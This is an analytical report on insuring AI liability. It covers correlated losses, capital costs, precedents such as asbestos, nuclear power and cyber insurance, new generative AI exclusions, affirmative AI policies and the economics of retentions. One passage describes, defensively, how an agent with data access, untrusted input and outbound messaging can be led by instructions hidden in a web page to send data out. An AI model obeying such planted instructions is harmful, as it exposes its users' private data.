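When an insurer of independent risks grows from 10,000 policies to a million, the standard deviation of its total claims falls from 10% of expected claims to 1%. If losses on any two policies have a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation stays at about 100%, so growth makes the insurer almost no safer.

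A rare failure that affects many policyholders at once can cause a very large loss even when the correlation between their claims is only 0.01. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 policyholders and the average claim is $1 million. In an ordinary year 0.9% of policyholders make a claim, but about once in a hundred years a flaw in a model they all use raises the proportion to 10.9%. The long-run average is 1%, and the correlation is exactly 0.01. The insurer pays about $90 million in an ordinary year and $1.09 billion in the bad one. There is a 90% chance that its first ten years will all be ordinary, and its records will then look like those of a pool with independent claims. To detect the risk, the insurer would have to find out which customers depend on which model, because more claims data would not reveal it.

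Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that arranged OpenAI's cover, told the Financial Times that insurers can't afford a developer's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses", according to CSIS. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and describes businesses' dependence on a few models as the clearest new obstacle to insuring AI. A failure in one of those models could also produce claims at many insurers at once. If those insurers have passed part of their risk to the same reinsurers, the reinsurers would bear losses from all of them.

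AI uses are too varied for an insurer to learn much about one from another, but they may still fail at the same time. A hospital's diagnostic tool and a bank's lending tool have different users, regulators and victims, but both may run on the same model, so a flaw in it could affect both.

The nearest real example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed computers around the world in July 2024, was fairly mild. Insured losses were somewhere between $400 million and $1.5 billion, and early reports suggest that cyber premiums hardly moved, according to Trout. But most firms had their machines running again within days, whereas no later update could undo the harm done by a model that misdiagnosed thousands of patients.

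There are too few frontier developers for pooling their risks to help much, even if their losses are independent. If each of five developers has a 1% chance a year of a $1 billion loss, their expected annual losses total $50 million, with a standard deviation of about $220 million.

### The cost of an insurer's capital

Regulators require an insurer to hold capital beyond its expected claims, so it can still pay in a bad year. The investors who supply this capital want a return for the risk of losing it.

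Suppose an insurer sells a developer a policy with a $1 billion limit, and each year has a 1% chance of a loss that uses up the whole limit. The expected loss is $10 million a year. If the insurer must hold the full $1 billion, and its investors want 8% a year on top of what the money earns in safe bonds, the capital costs $80 million a year. The annual premium is then about $90 million before running costs, nine times the expected loss.

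Better data would make little difference to this premium. If research showed that the chance of a loss was 0.1%, the expected cost would fall to $1 million, but the premium would fall only to $81 million.

The insurer could charge much less if the same capital could support several unrelated risks. Annual losses on ten independent policies of this kind would exceed $2 billion only about once in 9,000 years. If the insurer held $2 billion for all ten, the capital would cost $16 million per policy and the premium would be about $26 million. If one event could trigger all ten policies, the insurer would need $10 billion in capital and the premium would go back to $90 million, more than three times as much, although each policy's expected loss is the same.

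The example is close to what insurers suggest. After talking to them, Trout expects that a few large insurers might sell a developer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic cover for 6% to 10% of the limit, while ordinary cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5%. Trout expects the market to fail much above $500 million.

A developer that could raise $1 billion after a disaster has little reason to pay an insurer $90 million a year to keep that sum ready. Regulators require the insurer to hold capital against the developer's liabilities, but they don't require the developer to do so, so the developer can spend the money on chips and hope the loss never comes. For the richest developers, bearing an extreme loss themselves is therefore cheaper than insuring it, partly because nobody checks that they could pay.

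### Asbestos and the risk that the law will change

With a long-tailed risk, an insurer may have to wait decades instead of a year to learn what it owes, and the law and the science can change after it has set the premium.

Insurers sold asbestos manufacturers occurrence policies, which cover claims made after the policy ends, and priced them using the law and medical knowledge of the time. In the 1960s, studies of insulation workers showed how often the fibres caused cancer. In 1973, in *Borel v. Fibreboard*, a federal appeals court upheld a verdict that made manufacturers strictly liable for failing to warn workers. The insurers could not charge more for policies they had sold twenty years earlier. New science or a new ruling also affects many years of policies at once, so an insurer can't rely on profits from one year's policies to offset losses from another's.

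American courts haven't settled whether a chatbot is a product, so an insurer that sells an occurrence policy now has to price it without knowing how they will rule. Suppose the insurer expects 200 people to win an average of $500,000 each and sets aside $100 million. If the courts then take a broader view of liability, and twice as many people win twice as much on average, it owes $400 million.

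Trout concludes from the near-collapse of American liability insurance in the 1970s and 1980s that insurers need law that changes slowly and predictably. Claims may also arrive decades after the carelessness that caused them, too late for insurers to correct it in their usual way, by raising the customer's premium. Such delays don't always make cover expensive, though. Some scholars suspect that underwriters charge too little for policies with delayed claims, because they profit from the sale now and leave the claims to their successors.

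Capital also costs more when claims can arrive years later. If claims under the $1 billion policy could arrive for ten years, and the insurer had to hold the full limit throughout, the capital would cost $800 million, ignoring interest. In practice the insurer could release some of the capital as claims became less likely, but few customers would pay even $400 million.

A claims-made policy avoids most of this cost, because a claim made in a later year falls under that year's policy. If a flaw in a 2027 model comes to light in 2029, the insurer can raise the premium for 2030 or refuse to cover that model. The developer is still liable to everyone the model has already injured, but it no longer knows how much insurance will cost or whether it can buy any. It also keeps the risk that changes in the law or new scientific evidence will strengthen later claims against it.

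### Why insurers charge more when they don't know the odds

Insurers usually charge more for a risk when they are unsure of the odds, even if the expected cost is the same. Suppose an insurer puts two customers' chances of a claim at 1%. Decades of records support the figure for the first customer, but the insurer thinks the second customer's true chance is either 0.5% or 1.5% and has no idea which. According to Trout, insurers tend to price new risks high at first, both because they don't know the odds and because it is unclear exactly what the policy covers.

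This caution makes sense for an insurer with many similar customers. If the true chance of a claim is 1.5%, it is 1.5% for all 10,000 policies in the earlier pool, and the insurer receives about 150 claims instead of 100. If it is 0.5%, the insurer receives about 50. The standard deviation rises from 10 claims to about 51, even though no shared flaw connects the policyholders. Not knowing the odds has the same effect as a correlation of about 0.0025 between policies, and selling more policies doesn't reduce that correlation.

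Competition gives insurers another reason to add a margin. If five insurers estimate the same risk, the customer will probably buy from the one with the lowest estimate, which is also the most likely to be too low. Economists call this the *winner's curse*.

The margin should shrink as insurers see more claims, but AI is changing in the meantime. The cumulative number of American lawsuits over generative AI grew nearly elevenfold between 2021 and 2025, according to figures from Testudo, an AI insurance start-up, cited by CSIS. An insurer that priced its 2025 policies on the average of earlier years would have charged far too little. Trout dismisses the lack of data as true of every new risk, but accepts that insurers may struggle to keep up with such fast-moving technology.

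Insurers can also charge too little. Trout argues that in a new and competitive market, they may sell small policies cheaply to win customers and gather claims data. An insurer can afford to underprice a policy with a $5 million limit, but not one with a $1 billion limit.

### Pricing without a claims history

Insurers have covered many risks before they had much data. Trout, whose employer sells AI insurance, thinks AI should be easier to assess than nuclear power was, because testers can attack a live model cheaply and see how it fails. Insurers already know the cost of some consequences, such as a copyright suit.

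Testing works best when the policy covers the same failure that the test measures. For example, Munich Re sells cover against AI models performing badly and bases the price on the models' error rates, according to the Geneva Association (2025).

Liability is harder to test for. Suppose tests show that one in 100,000 of a chatbot's health answers is dangerous, and the chatbot gives 300 million health answers a week. It then gives 3,000 dangerous answers a week. These cause about 156 injuries a year if one in 1,000 of them injures someone, but only one or two if one in 100,000 does. Testing the model can't show which rate is right, because the rate depends on what people do with the advice. The number of claims also depends on who sues and wins.

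Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* similarly objects that its author has seen no public demonstration of every step from a test result to an estimate of how often losses will occur and how large they will be, and then to a price. The article quotes a June 2026 report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that current evaluation methods "were not designed for underwriting". The article adds that a company's test results are not independent if it also sells the insurance.

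Satellite insurance shows that insurers can cover a new technology without claims data, but it is a weaker precedent for insuring AI. Underwriters at Lloyd's of London insured Early Bird, the first commercial communications satellite, against damage before its launch in 1965, and by 1968 they were covering launches. They made expensive mistakes. In 1984 insurers paid about $180 million for two satellites that had failed to reach their proper orbits, and premiums rose sharply. But a satellite has a known price, and one failed launch rarely causes another, so space insurers always knew the most they could lose, even without a claims history.

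Cyber insurance is a closer parallel to AI insurance. According to the Geneva Association, the first cyber policies, in the late 1990s, offered narrow cover and very low limits. Trout judges insurers' later record by their *loss ratio*, the share of premiums they pay out in claims. Insurers usually want to keep it between 40% and 60%. In 2017 the ratio for American cyber insurance was only 32.4%, even though the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks that year caused about $3 billion in insured losses.

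That figure makes the cyber insurers look better than it should, because much of the cost fell on others. The drug company Merck alone claimed $1.4 billion for NotPetya under its property policies. Cyber loss ratios jumped in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes to the pandemic, but later returned to their earlier level. Trout also acknowledges that exclusions and low limits for catastrophes helped keep cyber insurance profitable.

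Trout's best evidence comes from nuclear power. In 1975 the Rasmussen report, a study for the American government, estimated that serious core damage would occur once in 20,000 years of reactor operation. A 1981 study calculated that insurers' premiums implied one serious accident in 400 years of operation, a rate fifty times higher. According to Trout, a 1992 review of actual accidents showed that the insurers' figure was more accurate.

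The 1981 estimate infers the chance of a loss from the premium. An insurer that charges $400,000 a year, after costs, for $160 million of cover will break even if it suffers one total loss in 400 years. But a premium also covers the cost of capital and a margin for uncertainty. Applying the same method to the $90 million premium for the $1 billion policy would suggest that the insurer expected a total loss every eleven years, when it actually expected one in a hundred. Unless the 1981 study removed these extra charges, the insurers may have come close to the truth merely by being cautious. The study also appeared two years after the accident at Three Mile Island, which could already have raised premiums.

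Good estimates of risk have not led to much larger policies. Insurers refused to cover nuclear plants until Congress intervened in 1957. They are now confident enough to pass less of the risk to reinsurers, but the American nuclear pool's maximum cover has barely grown since 1957, after adjusting for inflation.

### Terrorism and the pandemic

Before September 2001, American insurers generally included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks on 11 September caused $32.5 billion in insured losses, more than any earlier event. Insurers then excluded terrorism or raised their prices steeply. According to Trout, the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold.

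In 2020, pandemic lockdowns led many firms to claim on their business interruption insurance, which replaces the income a firm loses when it has to close. Insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns, and many believed their policies excluded pandemics anyway. The UK Supreme Court ruled largely for policyholders in January 2021, while most American courts sided with the insurers. Life insurers came through the pandemic fairly well because they had modelled epidemics and held capital against them.

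The insurers that lost money on terrorism and the pandemic had covered them in policies meant for something else, without charging for them. People in the industry knew about both dangers. Bombings in London in 1992 and 1993 had already driven reinsurers out of the British market for terrorism cover, as CSIS recounts, and life insurers had long planned for pandemics. Neither case fits neatly with Trout's conclusion that insurers price a danger quite well once they have recognised it, even if the odds are very uncertain, and fail when it has not occurred to them.

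Insurers may also refuse to cover a danger they recognise. In the late 1990s, many people feared that the millennium bug would make computers fail when the year 2000 began, and insurers wrote extensive exclusions into their policies in response.

Many businesses have *silent cover* for AI losses, which is cover under an older policy that neither names nor excludes AI. According to CSIS, the reinsurance broker Lockton Re warned in February 2026 that insurers selling general liability policies do not model, underwrite or price AI risks. These insurers are providing the cover without charging for it, as they did with terrorism before 2001, though this time many have started to withdraw it before a disaster.

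## What cover can AI companies buy today?

Businesses that use AI and the developers that build it face different insurance markets. A retailer's existing policies may already cover the mistakes a chatbot makes with its own customers. Insurers sell developers only a small part of the cover they might need for the mistakes their models make for everyone who uses them.

### What older policies still pay for

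The insurance broker Aon estimates that silent cover accounts for more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers carry, Hindustan Times reports. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that the vast majority of the risk from AI agents falls under older policies that weren't priced for it. Three of the report's authors work for Aon, so the two statements may rest on the same evidence. Others work for Anthropic, OpenAI, the insurer QBE and Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC).

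Different harms fall under different older policies. *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026), by the law firm Jones Day, gives examples. A crash caused by a self-driving vehicle fits general liability or product liability insurance. If a hiring tool discriminates against applicants, the employer may have a claim under its employment practices policy. When an AI failure halts a logistics platform, cyber or property insurance may cover the lost business.

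Insurers can contest such claims under their existing policy wording. General liability policies cover accidents, and an insurer may argue that harm from a system the customer deliberately deployed was not an accident. A professional liability insurer may argue that relying on a model's output is not a professional service, according to National Law Review.

Cyber and general liability insurance could also both exclude some harms. Cyber insurance usually excludes bodily injury, which a broker quoted in Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic* considers one of the most important gaps in the current system. If a chatbot's advice kills someone, the company that deployed it would therefore claim on its general liability policy, but insurers have started to exclude AI from those policies.

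### The new exclusions

A commercial general liability policy covers a business for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Most American insurers use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk. Three optional ISO exclusions for generative AI took effect in January 2026.

| ISO form | Policy it changes | What it removes, if generative AI is involved |
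|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

The third form applies to cover for goods a business has sold and work it has finished. Verisk defines generative AI as a machine-based system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* by Big “I”, a trade association of American insurance agents. The definition includes every large language model.

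The exclusions apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, even if AI is only one of the causes. *What construction companies should know*, by the broker Gallagher, gives the example of an error in an AI-assisted drawing that contributes to a structural failure. The insurer may refuse to pay even if the builder's own staff reviewed and approved the drawing. No court has yet ruled on how broadly this wording applies.

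A construction firm with the CG 40 47 exclusion on its policy would still have cover for most of its accidents, because most don't involve AI, but an AI developer would lose cover for nearly everything its product does. If OpenAI's general liability policy carried the exclusion, it wouldn't cover claims like those of the families now suing the company over deaths.

The insurer W. R. Berkley has written a broader AI exclusion than ISO's. It would bar claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including products that incorporate the technology, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. Unlike the ISO forms, it would apply to a bank's fraud filter that sorts payments without generating anything. Because the wording includes "alleged" use, a policyholder could lose its cover if a claimant asserted that it had used AI, even if it hadn't. Berkley wrote this exclusion for directors' and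 officers', professional and fiduciary liability policies, and has filed a separate one for general liability.

### Filing an exclusion and using it

Licensed American insurers generally have to file new policy wording with each state's regulator before they use it. In April 2026 The Information, a technology publication, reported that regulators had approved more than 80% of requests from large insurers' subsidiaries to exclude AI, according to CSIS. Insuraviews, which tracks filings, found an approval rate of just over 41% and a refusal rate below 1% in the first months of the year, according to Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*. The two approval rates are compatible if many of the filings Insuraviews counted were still pending. Regulators' reasons for refusing included overly broad wording and missing definitions of generative AI.

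The most widely quoted count of generative AI exclusions comes from Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance to contractors. It found 4,078 state-level records of these exclusions up to 31 July 2026, with 2,369 already in force, according to Rosanes in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*. There had been none in mid-2025.

The number of insurers involved is probably much smaller than 2,369, since one company that files the same form in forty states can produce forty records. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurers filed AI exclusions in 2026. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* describes all 2,369 as general liability exclusions, but Trades Coverage also counted exclusions for umbrella, package and professional policies.

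The count also leaves out most of the *surplus lines* market, where insurers cover unusual risks and generally don't have to file their wording. Nobody has a comparable count of the exclusions there. Justin Camara, who heads the American business of the insurer CFC, says AI is pushing more risk into this market (Sellers, 2026, *AI should inform underwriting decisions, not make them*).

"In force" means an insurer can attach the exclusion to policies in that state, but it may not have done so. Big "I" calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool", which an insurer might apply only to its riskiest customers or never use. AIG told the Illinois regulator it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions, and a spokesman later said the company adopts ISO's standard forms automatically. In November 2026 Bloomberg Law still described the rollout as limited. It advised policyholders to worry more about older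 exclusions that insurers could apply to AI claims, such as those for professional services or data.

Where insurers do use the exclusions, companies may lose cover for their largest losses first. About 40% of the generative AI exclusions that Insuraviews examined were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay for losses above the limits of a company's primary policies. Suppose a company has $50 million of cover, made up of $5 million of primary cover and $45 million of excess cover, and only the excess insurers exclude AI. If a court awards $30 million against the company over an AI error, the primary insurer pays $5 million and the company must pay the other $25 million itself.

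### Marsh's objection

In October 2026 Nick Studer, who runs the brokerage arm of Marsh, the largest insurance broker in the world, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step". He warned that exclusions would cause more disputes, and that Marsh would advise clients to look for another insurer if theirs imposed them, according to Hindustan Times.

Studer's main reason is that AI often changes how a familiar accident happens without creating a new kind of accident. He says it will be "impossible to unbundle" AI from the chain of causes (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). In the case of Gallagher's builder, if the software made the error, an engineer missed it and a subcontractor used weak steel, the builder and its insurer could spend years arguing over whether the collapse arose out of AI. They wouldn't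 need to settle that question under a policy without the exclusion.

Marsh negotiates for buyers, so its opposition to exclusions is no surprise, but its letter accepts that autonomous agents may create new exposures. Insurers can reasonably answer that without exclusions, they must either provide cover they haven't priced or turn down businesses that use AI, which would soon be most businesses. National Law Review describes exclusions as a middle ground.

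Competition may decide whether insurers use the forms they have filed. Big “I” describes a softening market, in which insurers compete harder for customers, and this makes Marsh's threat to move its clients more serious. Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, also says there have been very few AI claims so far. A few serious claims could persuade insurers to use the forms.

### Policies that name AI

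Several companies sell *affirmative cover*, which expressly includes AI losses. Some are insurers. Others, including Armilla, Testudo and AIUC, design and sell the policies, but insurers bear the losses. The table draws on Leung and colleagues, CSIS and Hindustan Times.

| Seller | What the policy covers | Start and published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | A model that performs worse than its vendor guaranteed | Since 2018; limits up to $50 million |
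| Armilla | Liability for model errors, such as false answers | Since April 2025; limit raised to $25 million in January 2026 |
| AIUC | Liability for failures of AI agents | Launched publicly in July 2025; limit of $50 million; tied to an audit |
| Testudo | AI liability of mid-sized businesses | Since January 2026 |
| CFC | AI losses, under seven existing kinds of policy | Since June 2026 |
| Coalition | AI-related cyber losses; the cost of responding to deepfakes | Since 2025 |
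| Apollo | Liability for autonomous systems | Vehicle programme for Uber announced in March 2026 |

Munich Re's policy pays out when a model's measured performance falls below what its vendor guaranteed. For example, a vendor might guarantee that its model will catch 95% of fraudulent payments and promise to compensate customers if it catches fewer. If the model catches only 90%, Munich Re covers the compensation the vendor owes. Nobody has to prove carelessness or wait for a court ruling, but the policy doesn't cover harm outside the guarantee.

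The liability policies from Armilla and AIUC apply when someone else makes a claim against the customer. They can cover a wider range of harm, but whether they pay depends on the contract's wording and the facts of the dispute.

Sellers also differ in what they check before they provide cover. Munich Re has itself evaluated an AI mortgage-screening tool whose performance it insures. AIUC ties its policy to an audit against a standard called AIUC-1. Underwriters at the insurer Beazley ask customers how they govern their use of AI. Asking questions costs less than testing, but it relies on customers knowing how their own systems behave. Trout and colleagues want insurers to test systems directly and use the scores when setting prices. The tests would include *red teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail.

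Public descriptions of these policies show how much an insurer might pay, but insurers generally don't publish the contracts, so the retentions (how much of each loss the customer must bear first) are mostly unknown.

Policy wording that does become public can be narrow. Some policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, according to Bloomberg Law. If a supplier replaces the model mid-year, the business using it may not be covered for the new one. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. Anthropic concedes that developers cannot fully control a model's outputs, so an insurer could argue that this exclusion applies to every frontier model.

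Trout and colleagues advise insurers to write affirmative policies but for now exclude losses that begin with a failure at the company supplying the model, because such a failure could affect thousands of policyholders at once. A business with that exclusion would be covered if it used a sound model badly, but not if the model was faulty. In that case it would bear most of the loss itself, because its contract with the developer probably caps what it can recover at a year's fees.

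PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some in the industry consider the warnings about silent cover overblown and part of a campaign to sell new policies. AIUC does profit if businesses stop relying on their older policies. But businesses that keep relying on them are assuming that insurers won't add exclusions at the next renewal, and insurers have spent a year getting permission to add them.

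### Which harms insurers claim to cover

Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, which gives a picture of the whole market. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations, relying mostly on insurers' published descriptions, regulatory filings and the trade press.

| Insurer's public position | Combinations | Share of those with a position |
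|---|---|---|
| Expressly covered | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |
| No position, or too little evidence | 969 | – |

These figures measure what insurers publicly say they cover, not what their contracts would pay. If a product page lists false answers as a covered risk, the study counts them as covered, even if conditions in the contract would rule out most claims. The study therefore treats 52.7% as an upper bound.

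The share also depends on the choice of products. Fourteen of the 26 are AI policies or AI additions to other policies, six are older kinds of insurance, and six are exclusions. Each has equal weight, so a start-up's policy with a $25 million limit counts as much as all ordinary cyber insurance. This is why more than half of the positions can be express cover even though Aon estimates that more than 90% of the risk is silent.

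Breadth of cover is also hard to compare. The study codes AIUC's policy as covering 44 of the 55 threats and Munich Re's as covering only 12. But it counts a general phrase such as "AI agent failure" as cover for every threat the phrase could plausibly include, whereas Munich Re promises something narrower and easier to check. The researchers coded Berkley's exclusions as removing 39 threats and ISO's as removing only three, though the ISO count is cautious and they expect ISO's wording to exclude many more in practice.

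The study is more useful for finding gaps. Nine products expressly cover intellectual property infringement and eight cover false answers, but none expressly covers harm from employees using AI tools that their employer hasn't approved. No product covers the combined losses that a failure in a widely used model could cause across many insurers' customers.

Leung and colleagues found that no insurer expressly covers or excludes a common weakness of AI agents. An agent is easy to exploit if it can read private data, takes in material from untrusted sources and can send messages out. A criminal can hide instructions in a web page, and the agent may follow them and send the data away. Leung and colleagues recommend removing one of the three abilities before looking for insurance, because the danger comes from how the customer has set up the agent and not from chance.

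### What developers can buy

Brokers told Hindustan Times that the biggest AI companies have ordinary general liability and cyber policies, and some have also bought specialist cover. The largest reported amount of cover is OpenAI's, at roughly $300 million. People who spoke to the Financial Times gave that figure, but Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) noted that the newspaper's report also contained conflicting accounts of it.

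Cover of $300 million may be close to the most the market can provide. Kevin Kalinich of Aon has said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from a single company, AI Central reports. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion in its copyright settlement. A developer could try to buy that much cover by combining specialist policies, but it would need thirty policies of $50 million each, and only a handful of companies sell them.

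Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that its insurance did not cover the full copyright settlement, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Prospectul de listare a Anthropic conține peste 90 de pagini*, which does not give the insurers' share. Anthropic has also promised uncapped compensation to some outside evaluators of its models and to some customers facing intellectual property claims. Any insurance policy has a limit, so Anthropic must bear part of that risk itself. The company also says that its cyber cover could be inadequate and that insurers might refuse claims or pay them late.

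Anthropic warns that it may be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. It also warns that a catastrophe could be too large for the whole industry, and mentions both insurers' "capacity" and their "expertise", as quoted by National Law Review. Capacity is the money to pay claims, and expertise is the ability to judge the risk and set a price, so an insurer could gain one and still lack the other.

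Companies going public have a reason to list every risk they can think of, because investors can sue over risks that weren't disclosed. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, an expert on stock market listings, who says long lists of risks are common. The warning about the whole industry is therefore weaker evidence than the settlement, which Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover.

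George Lewin-Smith, the chief executive of Testudo, says the biggest AI companies are willing and able to buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". His company gains customers and investors if people believe AI insurance is scarce, but Anthropic's prospectus describes the same shortage. Price alone doesn't explain the shortage, because the richest developers could afford what Trout expects insurers to charge for catastrophic cover. He expects annual premiums of 6% to 10% of the limit, or $120 million to $200 million for a $2 billion policy.

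Studer also thinks there is too little insurance capacity to cover every risk the AI boom creates, but says this is changing. Trout and colleagues think businesses deploying AI agents could buy billions of dollars of cover by 2030, provided insurers cooperate on incident data, safety standards and catastrophe models. They expect developers to need other arrangements, such as a mutual or catastrophe bonds, for the most extreme losses that frontier models might cause.

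### What a small policy is good for

Developers have reason to buy a policy even if it would pay only a small part of a large claim, because the insurer examines the risk and stakes its own money on its judgment. Underwriters often base AI policies on simulated tests of how often a system makes errors, which Hindustan Times likens to an audit of the technology. Insurers offer these policies to the major AI companies as a way to reassure investors and regulators, and can make cover conditional on particular safeguards.

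A policy should provide more reassurance if the insurer investigated the risk thoroughly. Technology errors-and-omissions insurance usually costs 0.3% to 3% of the policy limit per year, so a $50 million policy brings in $150,000 to $1.5 million annually. The insurer must also pay claims and running costs from that premium, so it can spend only part of it on investigation. It could afford to measure a chatbot's error rate, but probably not to keep a team of frontier AI specialists inside a developer for months.

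The insurer also has little reason to investigate harms it doesn't cover. A policy covering copyright claims shows that someone has looked at the developer's training data, but it isn't evidence that the developer's agents will stay inside their test environments. Even for harms it covers, the insurer pays only up to the policy's limit. With a limit of $50 million or less, it has no more money at stake in a $10 billion disaster than in a $50 million one.

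Insurance for a company's directors could also affect safety. David Sacks, who now serves on the White House's AI task force, has suggested that if staff report a safety problem internally under a voluntary industry agreement, an insurer might in some circumstances use the report to deny the directors cover. This would give directors a strong reason to fix reported problems, but also a reason to discourage staff from putting problems in writing.

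## How does a retention change how careful a company is?

A retention gives a company a reason to prevent accidents. To isolate this effect, we assume that the company can pay any judgment and is strictly liable, and that its victims always sue and recover exactly what they lost. Shavell's *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (2000) sets out the standard economic model, which makes the same assumptions.

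A company spends *x* a year on precautions. The yearly chance of an accident is *p*(*x*), which falls as *x* rises, and an accident causes a loss *L*. Precautions and accidents together cost society an expected

*x* + *p*(*x*)*L*

a year. Another dollar of precaution is worth spending as long as it lowers the expected loss by more than a dollar. The efficient amount is therefore the *x* at which −*p*′(*x*)*L* = 1, where *p*′(*x*) is the change in the chance of an accident per extra dollar. An uninsured company pays for both the precautions and the accidents, so it chooses this amount without any regulator telling it to.

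If the company has full insurance at a premium that doesn't depend on its precautions, an accident costs it nothing beyond the premium, so its cheapest choice is to spend nothing on care. With a retention *R*, its expected cost is *x* + *p*(*x*)*R* plus the premium, and it spends on care until −*p*′(*x*)*R* = 1. It therefore takes as much care as it would if it were uninsured and accidents cost *R* instead of *L*.

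### The $50 million threshold

A precaution might cost $1 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a $100 million loss from 5% to 3%. It lowers the expected loss by 2% of $100 million, or $2 million, which is twice its cost. An insured company saves only 2% of its retention, so it takes the precaution if its retention is more than $50 million, the level at which that saving equals the $1 million cost.

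The same arithmetic works for any precaution. If a precaution lowers the expected loss by $2 for each dollar spent, the company will pay for it only if the company retains more than half of the loss. If the precaution lowers the expected loss by $20 per dollar, the company needs to retain only more than a twentieth. The table gives the retention needed for two sizes of loss.

| Fall in expected loss per dollar spent | Retention needed, $100 million loss | Retention needed, $10 billion loss |
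|---|---|---|
| $200 | $0.5 million | $50 million |
| $20 | $5 million | $500 million |
| $2 | $50 million | $5 billion |
| $1.10 | $91 million | $9.1 billion |

Even a small retention therefore leads a company to take the most cost-effective precautions, which gives some support to Trout's view that small deductibles can have a disproportionate effect. Raising the retention from $91 million to the full $100 million adds only precautions that barely pay for themselves. But even a large retention may be a tiny fraction of the loss from a catastrophe. If the possible loss is $10 billion, a company with a $50 million retention will ignore a safeguard that prevents $100 of expected harm for every dollar it costs.

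### When the insurer can see the precaution

The result changes if the insurer can check whether the company has taken the precaution and sets the premium to match. With a $10 million retention, the insurer covers the other $90 million. The precaution then saves the company $200,000 on its own share (2% of $10 million) and $1.8 million on its premium (2% of $90 million). The total saving is $2 million at every retention, so even a fully insured company takes the precaution.

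Insurers usually see only part of what their customers do. Suppose the insurer lowers the premium by a share *s* of what the precaution saves it in claims. The company then takes the precaution if *R* + *s*(100 − *R*) is more than 50, in millions of dollars.

| Share of the saving passed on | Retention needed |
|---|---|
| None | $50 million |
| 10% | $44 million |
| 25% | $33 million |
| 40% | $17 million |
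| More than 50% | None |

Retention and monitoring are therefore substitutes, so the more closely an insurer can monitor a company, the less of the loss the company has to retain. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, points out that complete monitoring allows a contract that penalises the wrong behaviour, which leaves the customer free to insure as much as it likes. Harris and Raviv (1979), in *Optimal Incentive Contracts with Imperfect Information*, prove that monitoring brings no gain if the person taking the precautions is risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average outcome, because that person can bear the entire loss.

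Most insurance lies between the two. Holmstrom proves that any signal about care, however noisy, can improve a contract if it costs nothing to collect and adds information beyond the loss itself. An insurer could limit the expense of collecting such signals by investigating only after a bad enough loss or auditing customers at random, then base its terms on what it finds.

A retention should affect a frontier developer's care most where outsiders find that care hardest to judge. An insurer can check whether the developer restricts access to its models' weights, but it would struggle to find out whether managers took a worrying test result seriously or looked for a reason to dismiss it.

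### Why a company might choose to retain more

A company with full cover could promise to take the precaution, but once it had the policy it would save $1 million by breaking the promise. An insurer that can't check will expect this and charge for a 5% risk, or $5 million. If the company retains $60 million instead, the insurer knows that the precaution is in its customer's interest, so it can charge for a 3% risk on the remaining $40 million, or $1.2 million. The company also spends $1 million on the precaution and expects $1.8 million in retained losses, so it pays $4 million a year on average, $1 million less than with full cover.

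Shavell makes the same point with a $1,000 precaution that cuts the chance of a $100,000 loss from 10% to 7%. Full cover costs $10,000 and $60,000 of cover costs $4,200, so even a buyer who dislikes risk may prefer to bear $40,000 of the loss. Under these assumptions, victims receive full compensation whatever cover the company buys and nobody outside the contract is worse off, so Shavell concludes that the state should neither forbid nor require liability insurance.

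A law that forces developers to keep the first loss therefore needs a reason that this model leaves out. Two such reasons are insolvency and the fact that injurers often escape liability. If victims recover their losses only half the time, the precaution saves even an uninsured company only $1 million, which is what it costs, so no retention, however large, would give the company a reason to take more care. An insurer that monitored the company wouldn't help either, because it would lower the premium only by what it expected to save on claims.

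How careful a company is also depends on the liability rule. Under negligence, a company that takes the care courts demand owes nothing for the accidents that still happen. If courts would demand the $1 million precaution, taking it removes the company's whole 5% chance of paying, not just two percentage points, so the company takes it at any retention above $20 million. In practice the company would still face some risk, because courts make mistakes and employees are sometimes careless whatever their employer does. Negligence also gives the company no such incentive to take precautions that courts don't ask about, which Weil thinks include delaying a release.

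### Fixed retentions and shares of the loss

Some precautions make accidents less likely, and others reduce the damage when they happen. The survey *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard* (Parra and Winter, 2023) uses burglar alarms as an example of the first kind and fire sprinklers as an example of the second. For an AI developer, testing before release mainly prevents failures, while releasing a model to a few customers first, monitoring its behavior and being able to withdraw it quickly mainly limit the damage.

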